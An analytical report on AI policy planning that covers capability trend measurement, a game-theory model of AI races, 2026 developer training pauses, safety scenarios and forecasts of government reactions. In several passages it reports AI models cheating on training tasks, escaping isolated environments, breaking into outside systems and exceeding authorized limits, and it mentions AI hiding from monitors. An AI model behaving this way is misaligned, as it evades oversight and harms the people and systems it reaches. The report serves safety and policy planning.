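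The two-month column is a guess about what could happen if progress sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The review covered one company and used a different measure from METR's chart, so it does not show that the doubling time for task length has halved. But it does give planners a reason not to assume that the rate will stay fixed for two years.

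The same formula can show how early a warning has to come. If a catastrophe required a model that could do tasks ten times as long as the model that gave the warning could, and task length doubled every four months, governments would have about 13 months to act. A rule that took a year would arrive just in time, while one that took 17 months, like the Oil Pollution Act, would be too late. If task length doubled every two months, governments would have less than seven months. Nobody knows the right multiple, which could be two or a thousand instead of ten.

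### Why task length is not the same as danger

The doubling time is more reliable than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if METR's estimates of human times were wrong by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the task lengths could be 2.3 times too high or too low.

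A doubling also does not always mean the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily with length after that. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

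METR's tests have mostly used tasks that a computer can mark, which are also the ones AI companies find easiest to train on. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks suggest. Naam also found that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could do at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. These findings are a good reason to doubt that AI will soon do months of research on its own. They are less reassuring about hacking, because a program can often check whether an attack has worked.

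METR itself finds the newest models difficult to assess. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research were becoming harder to measure.

Even a perfect measure of task length would miss much of what makes AI dangerous, including what a system will try to do, how many copies are running and what they can reach. In July, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together on the break-in. An agent that spends one minute sending a stolen password to a criminal can do more harm than one that spends a month writing harmless software. Danger therefore does not rise in proportion to task length. A model that can handle tasks 64 times as long may be only slightly more dangerous if security has also improved, or far more dangerous if it has become able to hide from the people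 monitoring it.

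## Would a serious incident slow competing AI developers?

Governments would have more time to react to a serious AI incident if developers slowed down on their own. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan argues that even the danger of a catastrophe that could kill them along with everyone else would not slow developers down. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some of their training after the break-ins of 2026, but only for days or weeks.

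### A race in which the danger cancels out

Tan's model has two identical players, which could be companies or countries. Each is able to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The one that deploys first is the leader, and the other is the follower. Their payoffs depend on five quantities:

- *V* is the value of AGI if it is safe.
- *π* is the probability that it is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research.
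- *D* is what a catastrophe would cost each player.
- *I* is the cost of deploying, which only the leader pays.
- *S* is the follower's share of the value.

leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is in both formulas because an AGI that escaped control would harm everyone, no matter who built it. Tan sets *S* close to zero because he expects the first AGI to give its owner overwhelming economic and military power.

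A player is indifferent between leading and following when the two payoffs are equal. The cost of catastrophe is then on both sides of the equation, so it drops out:

V = I ÷ [(1 − 2S)π]

If AGI is worth more than this, each player would rather lead than follow, however large *D* is.

Suppose AGI is worth 20 to the leader and nothing to the follower, costs the leader 8 to deploy, and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe and each player loses 100. The leader can expect 16 − 20 − 8 = −12 and the follower −20, so leading is better by 8. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe instead, the leader can expect −192 and the follower −200, so leading is still better by 8.

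With a catastrophe cost of 100, the leader can expect to gain from deploying AGI only if it is worth more than 35. But each player prefers leading to following once AGI is worth more than 10. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region" because players there deploy even though they expect a net loss. With a catastrophe cost of 1,000, the region runs from 10 to 260.

### How a warning could speed up the race

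The danger no longer cancels out of the comparison between leading and following if a developer trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, the developer's expected payoff is −12 from leading and −30 from following, so leading is better by 18. If the loss is 1,000, leading is better by 108.

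Tan calls the extra advantage the "saviour premium". It equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities, so it grows with the danger. A warning that makes catastrophe look worse therefore gives this developer more reason to go first. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reasoned this way, since each has justified building advanced AI partly by the risk of leaving it to someone else.

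Tan assumes that a warning changes how bad people think a catastrophe would be, but an incident may also change how likely they think one is. If both players lowered their estimate of the chance of safety from 80 to 50 percent, the advantage of leading would fall from 8 to 2, and at 40 percent it would disappear. So even in Tan's formula, evidence that AI is harder to control than developers had thought can slow the race.

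How developers respond may therefore depend on whose AI caused the incident. A developer whose own agents break into another company has reason to doubt its safety work, while a rival that reads about it might conclude that it should try to build more advanced AI first.

### Making the responsible developer pay

Tan's main remedy is a liability that only the leader would pay if its AGI turned out to be unsafe. In the first example, a liability of 50 lowers the leader's expected payoff from −12 to −22. The follower's payoff stays at −20, so each player would now rather follow. Any liability above 40 has this effect when AGI is worth 20.

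To make the leader fully account for the harm to both players, the liability would have to be twice *D*, or 200 in the example. The leader would then deploy only if AGI were worth at least 60. Tan admits that no company could pay twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that a smaller liability would still help, especially against disasters that people survive.

Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, so he proposes taking a deposit from developers in advance. A developer that deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate would forfeit its deposit, even if nothing went wrong. The liability in his formula applies only if the AGI is unsafe, which has a 20 percent chance of happening in the example, so it has to exceed 40 to deter the developer. If the developer were certain to lose its deposit, any amount above 8 would be enough.

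The rival could also be guaranteed part of the prize. In the example, a 25 percent share would remove the advantage of leading. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a promise to share very large profits from AI. But rival states would need a way to enforce that promise against whichever of them had just become the most powerful.

### What if neither side deploys?

Tan compares leading with following, but if neither player deploys, both get 0. In the first example, 0 is better for each of them than −12 or −20, so a developer that was sure its rival would wait should wait too.

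Suppose the developer isn't sure, and thinks that if it waits, its rival will deploy with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is then −20*p* from waiting and −12 from going first, so it should deploy only if *p* is above 60 percent. With a catastrophe loss of 1,000, the threshold rises to 96 percent. Because waiting might now prevent the catastrophe, its size matters again. A frightening incident could therefore slow both developers if each expected it to slow the other.

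Distrust makes this harder. If a developer thinks its rival's AGI has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, the two thresholds are 40 and 64 percent, so the developer needs less evidence that its rival is about to deploy.

Tan recognizes that his result depends on assuming that the race is already under way and that a player expects its rival to keep accelerating. He contrasts his model with one in a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players decide whether to start racing. They found that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

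*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of two states. The states race if both think the danger is small compared with the prize, and pause if both think it is large enough. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the state that is ahead may pause while the one behind races to catch up. Whether a warning helps therefore depends on which situation the states were in and how much it changes each state's view of the danger.

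### The other assumptions

Tan points out that the catastrophe cost would still cancel out with more players, but restraint would be harder. A single rival's 20 percent chance of deploying is well below the 60 percent threshold. If five such rivals decide independently, the chance that at least one deploys is 67 percent.

In the AI industry of 2026, the winner does not take nearly everything. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic as winning the race, yet OpenAI was still one of its strongest competitors. A developer that loses a few weeks can recover them. This might change if AI systems could improve themselves so quickly that a small lead became permanent.

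Assuming that a disaster would harm all developers equally is reasonable for human extinction but not for most warning shots. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was the company that faced a lawsuit and a Senate investigation. Such consequences work much like Tan's liability, though they are far smaller than the harm from a catastrophe. They give a developer its own reasons to prevent a small incident, even if it would race towards a much larger one.

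Finally, the model does not include a government that reacts to events. Tan writes that a warning shot could still work if it led regulators to impose liability or make developers share the prize. His claim that warning shots will fail therefore applies only if the rules stay the same afterwards, and a planner needs to find out whether they would.

### A model in which learning slows adoption

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman reached a more cautious conclusion about how quickly to use a risky technology. They asked what would be best for society if people could learn over time whether the technology was dangerous.

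A simple example shows why waiting helps. Suppose a technology has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is dangerous, there is a 50 percent chance each year that the danger becomes apparent. After one year without trouble, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 5 percent, and after two years to about 3 percent. It makes sense to use the technology in a few industries first and extend it to others as confidence grows, especially if some industries could not easily go back to their old methods.

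Acemoglu and Lensman found that it is usually best to adopt a technology slowly at first and then speed up. They also found that it may be best to adopt a technology more slowly when it improves faster, if the damage it could do is large and grows with its productivity.

Tan also assumes that waiting makes AI safer, so learning does not explain why the two models give different results. The crucial difference is that Acemoglu and Lensman's best path is the one a single authority would choose for the whole of society, and nobody can overtake this authority while it waits. In the first example in Tan's model, such an authority would hold AGI back until it was worth 60, while competing players would deploy it once it was worth 10.

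Acemoglu and Lensman do not expect businesses to follow the best path on their own, because a business that pays for only part of the damage has too little reason to hold back. Quartz summarized their preferred remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular industries. Joshua Gans, another economist who models learning about harm, found that liability often works better than restrictions set in advance, which is encouraging for accidents after which a lawsuit is still possible. These findings support regulating after a warning, but they do not show that competing developers would slow down without regulation.

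### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The best evidence on what developers do comes from 2026. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding.

| Developer | What it paused | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its reinforcement learning environments, from April | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, after the July break-in | Two weeks |
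| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August; OpenAI gave no start date |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, after its own incidents | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, in September | 11 days |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the summer pauses to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it would slow Astra's development, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading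 developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and to monitor its models more closely. It estimated that monitoring a model added about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run it. Smaller training runs continued, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August.

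The new controls failed in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It then set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October.

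OpenAI also held back a finished product. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's main pause followed incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and had resumed them by 31 August. The company wanted time to install software that could detect and block escape attempts as they happened.

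Anthropic's April freeze came before any of these break-ins. The company had noticed that its models were learning to cheat on their training tasks and it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found problems in more than 10 percent of its training environments. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features. So a developer may slow down because of problems it finds privately, without a public incident.

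Almost all of this information comes from the companies. They had an incentive to describe their pauses as serious, and outsiders could not check how much other work had continued.

### Did rivals use the time?

No public evidence shows that a competitor sped up because OpenAI or Anthropic had paused. The two companies' summer pauses probably overlapped, so neither had much opportunity to take advantage of the other's pause.

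Rivals released models during OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, according to 9to5Google. Developers spend months preparing a new model, so both companies almost certainly planned these releases before OpenAI paused. A better test would be whether they ran more training than planned during the pause, but neither company has published that information.

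OpenAI also lost little ground by pausing. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a rival that kept going would gain only about 8 percent in two weeks, even if OpenAI made no progress. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its large run. The company said it had built the model with its largest training run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

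These pauses are evidence against the simplest reading of Tan's model, in which competitors never slow down for safety, but they fit a more careful reading better. Both companies had learned that their own systems were less safe than they had thought, both faced consequences that their rivals did not, and neither gave up a decisive advantage by pausing. Tan's model is about the final decision to deploy AGI, when a two-week delay might mean losing everything, and nothing in 2026 tested how companies would act then.

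Still, the pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest run without waiting for any other company to promise restraint, and neither company stopped long enough to lose its position.

### Calls for a slower industry

Meanwhile, employees and leaders at both companies were asking for broader coordination across the industry. In its August post, Anthropic distinguishes between a company putting its own safety ahead of speed and an industry agreeing to slow down together. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for more coordination. Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for such coordination as soon as possible.

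On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. It proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

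The second step needs a government even if every company is willing, because competitors that agree to limit their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked for an exemption. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulating all the leading American developers would be the most effective method, since it would cover those that refused to cooperate.

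Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, he did not think companies had to wait for an antitrust exemption or a law before starting. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue while companies held back new abilities from the public. Holding back releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September.

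Karpf noted that Amodei was asking everyone to slow down while running the company that was ahead. *The American Conservative* argued that the resulting rules would protect large developers from new competitors. A leading company risks losing its lead if it slows down alone, but can keep it if it persuades everyone to slow down. Amodei could therefore be expected to make this proposal whether he was sincerely worried or protecting his business. His commitment to admit evaluators does little to show which, because it need not slow Anthropic down much.

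Evaluators could still change the race by telling each developer what its rivals were doing. In the earlier example, a developer should wait unless it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to deploy, and a trusted report could lower that estimate. Reports would be harder to get from another country. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a more capable AI looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

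Tan warns that good information could also make the end of a race more dangerous. A developer could spend longer on safety if evaluators reported that a rival was still years from AGI, but might deploy an unsafe system to avoid losing if they reported that the rival was nearly ready. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize for whoever comes second.

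## How do existing safety plans and forecasts treat government reactions?

Some AI plans and forecasts leave governments out. Others describe a single scenario in which governments react to events, recommend what governments should do, or set out separate plans for different political conditions. All of these can inform planners, but few estimate how likely a given incident is to lead to a given response.

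### Leaving governments out

Holden Karnofsky's nearcasts assume that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's, with roughly the same politics. His *A playbook for AI risk reduction* treats politics as something people can work on. It covers alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), standards and monitoring, AI projects that are both successful and careful, and information security. Karnofsky thought this was about as much of a plan as people needed for the time being. That is reasonable if all four kinds of work help no matter what governments do, but a serious incident could change which of them matters most, for example by making standards much easier to pass.

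The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made some forecasts on the condition that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, which excludes any slowdown that governments impose. Suppose such a forecast gives a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2030, and a planner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that governments will slow development enough to rule that out. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 50 = 35 percent. Someone who quotes the 50 percent as a plain prediction has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that governments won't slow development.

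Keeping the two estimates separate makes it easier to see where people disagree. The estimates aren't independent, though, because fast progress could cause the incidents that lead governments to act.

### One story with two endings

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, includes government reactions. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems take over more and more of its research.

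The US government reacts to three developments. After China steals one of OpenBrain's best models early in 2027, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and authorizes cyberattacks on the Chinese project. Later, when officials realize how quickly AI is improving itself, they consider taking computing power from OpenBrain's American rivals and draw up plans for attacking Chinese data centres. Then, in October, a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company representatives to oversee OpenBrain.

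The story has two endings, depending on what the committee decides to do with the suspect model. In one, the committee keeps using it, partly because China is only months behind, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and brings in outside researchers, who help build safer models. People survive, but a small group ends up with enormous power.

The split is useful to a planner because the same leak leads to both endings. In the story, officials see the theft as a Chinese threat, so they protect OpenBrain and help it stay ahead. The leak makes them doubt OpenBrain's own AI, so they start to supervise the company. But even if each step is plausible, a story cannot show how often a leak would lead to supervision.

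In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander credits AI 2027 with predicting the rise of coding agents and "something like the fight over Fable", the Anthropic model that the government suspended in June 2026. Alexander helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge, and the resemblance to the Fable case is loose. Officials worried about China in both cases, but in AI 2027 they drew closer to the leading company, whereas in June they forced Anthropic's model off the market.

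### Assuming that governments choose well

AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It is subtitled "Plan A", and the group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise arrive in 2030.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a plan in which the two countries agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI, with ways to verify that both are complying. They spend the extra decade solving alignment, spreading power widely and keeping the transition reversible. The world still changes very quickly, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

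Plan A begins with several shocks, like the release of Claude Mythos Preview, that convince the US government the situation is getting out of control. After the actual release, the White House settled for a voluntary framework. More shocks might have a stronger effect, but this first response is not very encouraging.

Some readers objected that the scenario assumes the United States makes only good decisions. One argued that a deal with China would need a president with firm support from the right and at least some trust from the left, and doubted that anyone could negotiate such a deal within three or four years. Another worried that whoever had the power to limit AI would abuse that power.

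The group can fairly reply that a recommendation doesn't have to be likely, and the group says only that Plan A is "plausible enough to aim for". A planner can use Plan A to work out what a good response would require, such as a way for each country to check what the other is training. But a company planning for next year also needs to know how likely this response is and what to do if it never happens.

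### A plan for each level of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) dealt with this uncertainty by writing several plans. Each plan is for a different level of political will to reduce the risk that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend.

Greenblatt's Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which would allow about ten years of safety work and a slow, controlled increase in AI's abilities. It closely resembles the AI Futures Project's plan of the same name. In Greenblatt's Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company has to rely on its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, safety work has very little support inside the company, so a small team does what it can with limited computing power. Plan E assumes even less political will.

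This approach connects politics to technical decisions. With ten years, researchers could try to understand AI systems thoroughly before relying on them. Greenblatt expects that a company with only a few months would hand work over to AI quickly, using methods that might be "janky". A company preparing for Plan C might therefore want to know which of its projects would still be worth doing if an incident suddenly gave it two more years.

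An incident can also reduce the time available for safety work. The US government might respond to a Chinese breakthrough by pressing its own companies to go faster, and a company that had expected to spend nine months on safety might then have only one. A government can be determined to act on AI without aiming to make it safe, so planners need to consider which policies it would choose as well as how strongly it would act.

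### A plan for each kind of policy

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes four scenarios that differ by policy and rates the risks of each. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development. One of the risks is "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with harmful conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

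| Scenario | What governments do | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI development, then stop it worldwide | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The United States races to build advanced AI and control its development everywhere | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Governments mostly leave development to private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
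| Threat of Sabotage | Countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The table shows how a reaction can reduce one risk while raising another. Suppose terrorists use a commercial AI model to make a biological weapon, and the United States responds by moving AI development into a secret national project. On MIRI's ratings, the risk of misuse falls from high to low, but the risk of war rises to high and the risk of losing control of AI stays high. Officials could point to the lower risk of misuse as a success.

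The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they favour the policy that MIRI already supported. The low risk ratings for a halt also depend on governments being able to enforce it, which the researchers admit would be difficult. Someone who expected countries to cheat might rate the risk of war under a halt higher.

The agenda considers how one scenario could turn into another. The researchers expect the Light-Touch scenario to end as AI becomes more important to armies and economies. They ask how a national project could recognize that its strategy was too dangerous, and how countries could move from threats of sabotage to an agreement. They also ask how governments should respond to an AI emergency and learn the right lessons from it. These are among about 400 research questions, so the agenda is more useful for identifying what planners need to find out than for predicting what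 an incident would cause.

Real policy may not fit neatly into one scenario. The Trump administration's approach in June 2026 was mostly Light-Touch, but not for Anthropic.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, instead sorts scenarios by whether AI-automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one dominant developer or several competing ones build advanced AI. Each of its five scenarios has two endings, so a planner who correctly identifies the starting conditions still has to prepare for more than one outcome.

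### How would a disaster change the forecasts?

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's study of how worsening AI incidents would change people's estimates of the risk. In April and May 2023, 22 participants spent eight weeks debating one another and making forecasts. Eleven were specialists who worried about AI, and 11 were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

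At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic gave 0.1 percent.

Participants estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and how likely a catastrophe would be if each one happened. The researchers then calculated the chance of catastrophe that each person's answers implied if the event did not happen. One question described escalating disasters, meaning two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people. Participants answered one version in about ten minutes and another in about an hour. The table gives the median answers.

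| | One warning shot, 10 minutes | Escalating disasters, 10 minutes | Escalating disasters, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worried group:** chance of the event by 2030 | 17% | 9% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 32% | 37% | 17% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 22% | 23% | 23% |
| **Sceptics:** chance of the event by 2030 | 3% | 0.2% | 0.25% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 0.25% | 0.32% | 1.3% |
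| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Escalating disasters made a catastrophe seem more likely to the worried group in the ten-minute version but less likely in the one-hour version. The group had only 11 people, so a few changed answers could account for much of the difference, and the wording may also have differed. But there is a sensible reason why a terrible event could lower someone's estimate.

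Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50 percent if it is hard and zero if it is easy. Her overall estimate is 25 percent. Then a disaster makes her 90 percent sure that AI is hard to control. If governments do nothing, her estimate rises to 0.9 × 50 = 45 percent. But if the disaster leads to rules that cut the 50 percent risk to 20 percent, her estimate falls to 0.9 × 20 = 18 percent. Any rules that cut that risk below about 28 percent would leave her overall estimate lower than before the disaster, even though she is now more confident that AI is hard to control.

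The researchers later gave this as the main explanation for the worried group's lower estimate. The sceptics' estimate rose 13-fold, but only to 1.3 percent. It rose because many of them already expected society to respond well to early signs of danger, and a second, larger disaster would show that the response to the first had failed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists different expectations about society's response among the main causes of the overall disagreement.

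The type of event probably matters as well. In a separate exercise, where only four to six experts answered each question, they thought extinction more than twice as likely if a warning shot occurred in which AI took over administrative power. The institute suggested that such an event might provoke a less useful reaction than deaths would, or be harder to recover from.

### When the forecasters saw a real reaction

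GPT-4 had come out just before the 2023 study began, so participants saw the public and politicians respond to it during the study. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited that response as a reason. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown now seemed more likely. Another went from 21 to 18 percent after deciding that at least the European Union and the United States would probably adopt regulation that meaningfully reduced the risk. The EU did adopt detailed duties for developers, but Congress had passed no comparable law by December 2026, so this participant had expected too much from the United States.

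The policy forecasts also show that people can disagree about how likely a government reaction is without thinking it matters much. The median worried participant gave an 80 percent chance that the United States would require tests of AI systems before deployment by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 10 percent. Yet in both groups, the median participant's estimate of the chance of catastrophe did not depend on whether this happened. An enforced international pause of at least six months would have lowered the worried group's estimate to 9 percent, but they gave such a pause only a 5 percent chance of happening.

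These numbers do not measure how much good the policies would do. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that governments might pass strict rules because AI had become more alarming. A useful rule could then leave a forecaster's estimate unchanged, because the bad news that prompted it would cancel out its benefit. A better survey would ask about the same disaster twice, once with a strong government response and once without, and then ask how likely the strong response was.

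### What can people learn from playing out a crisis?

In a wargame, players make governments' decisions themselves instead of predicting them as they would in a survey. In Intelligence Rising, one of the longest-running wargames about AI, players act as governments and technology companies as AI becomes more powerful. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years.

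In wargames, races to build AI were destabilizing, international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks, and company and national interests were hard to align. This suggests that a rival's progress may be enough to provoke a government, even without an accident. In AI 2027, which also drew on wargames, the White House becomes more aggressive when China steals a model, months before anyone outside the company learns that the AI may be dangerous.

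But we can't tell from 43 games how likely a real government is to do the same. The organizers write the rules and often decide what happens after each move, so if they believe races are dangerous, races will tend to go badly in the game. Players also know the game is about AI and expect something dramatic to happen, while a real president may be thinking about an election or a war when the first reports arrive.

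Role-play also leaves out much of what slowed the American response in 2026. A player can announce a licensing law in a minute, but a real bill has to get past committee heads, lobbyists and a possible veto. Game designers could add such obstacles, but they would have to guess how strong to make them.

Games are better at revealing gaps in a plan. For example, two players might discover that each thought the other had the authority to shut down a data centre. Organizers could also learn more about reactions by randomly assigning similar groups different incidents, such as a theft in one game and an escaped AI agent in another. If the thefts usually led to races and the escapes to safety rules, planners would have a reason to prepare for the two differently, though they would still need evidence from real governments.

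## How can a plan model the reaction to an incident?

To include government reactions, a planner has to estimate how likely an incident is to produce a helpful rule, and whether the rule would arrive in time. The formula below combines these estimates. It is an illustration rather than a published model, and its inputs are invented.

### A formula for useful rules

The planner first sorts incidents into classes, such as minor and serious, and chooses four numbers for each class:

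- *λ* (lambda) is the average number of incidents a year.
- *p* is the chance that an incident produces a binding rule.
- *q* is the chance that such a rule addresses the danger the plan is about.
- *L* is the reaction lag in years.

The planner also needs *T*, the number of years left before the moment that matters most, such as the deployment of transformative AI.

Multiplying λ by *p* and *q* gives the expected number of useful rules that a class of incident produces per year. Only incidents in the first *T* − *L* years count, because a later incident would produce its rule after the deadline. Multiplying each class's yearly number by *T* − *L* and adding the results gives the expected number of useful rules in force by the deadline. If the lag *L* is longer than the available time *T*, no incidents count and the total is zero.

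That number is an average, and the planner wants the chance of getting at least one rule. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the formula is:

chance of at least one useful rule = 1 − exp(−Σ λpq·max(0, T − L))

Here Σ means "add up the classes", and exp(−x) is the chance that something doesn't happen at all when it happens *x* times on average. To see why, suppose the expected number of rules is 0.168, and divide the period into 1,000 short intervals. Each interval has a 0.0168 percent chance of producing a rule. The chance that none of them does is 0.999832 raised to the power of 1,000, which is about 85 percent, the same as exp(−0.168).

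In the example, a minor incident might be a chatbot that threatens its users, and a serious one might be a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

| | Minor incidents | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year (λ) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a binding rule (*p*) | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Chance that the rule addresses the danger (*q*) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Lag in years (*L*) | 1 | 1 |
| Useful rules a year (λ*pq*) | 0.024 | 0.06 |

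Together the two classes produce 0.084 useful rules a year, or about one every 12 years. With three years available, incidents in the first two years count, and the chance of at least one useful rule is about 15 percent. With 18 months available, only incidents in the first six months count, and the chance is about 4 percent. Halving the time therefore cuts the chance by almost three quarters.

Now suppose people prepare for a serious incident by drafting a rule that fits the danger and lining up support for it. This raises *q* for serious incidents from 0.4 to 0.7 and cuts their lag from a year to six months.

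| | 3 years available | 18 months available |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 15% | 4% |
| Better-aimed rule only | 23% | 6% |
| Shorter lag only | 18% | 7% |
| Both | 27% | 11% |

With three years available, targeting the rule better helps more than speeding it up. With only 18 months, speeding it up helps slightly more, because the shorter lag doubles the period in which a serious incident can still lead to a rule in time. A planner who expects transformative AI soon should therefore give more priority to speed, for example by looking for agencies that could act under existing law.

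### Rates and attention that change

The formula assumes a constant rate of incidents, which is unlikely if people use AI more every year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, calculates an insurer's expected loss as severity × probability × usage. Probability and usage determine λ. If people use agents three times as much and each use becomes half as likely to go wrong, incidents will still rise by 50 percent.

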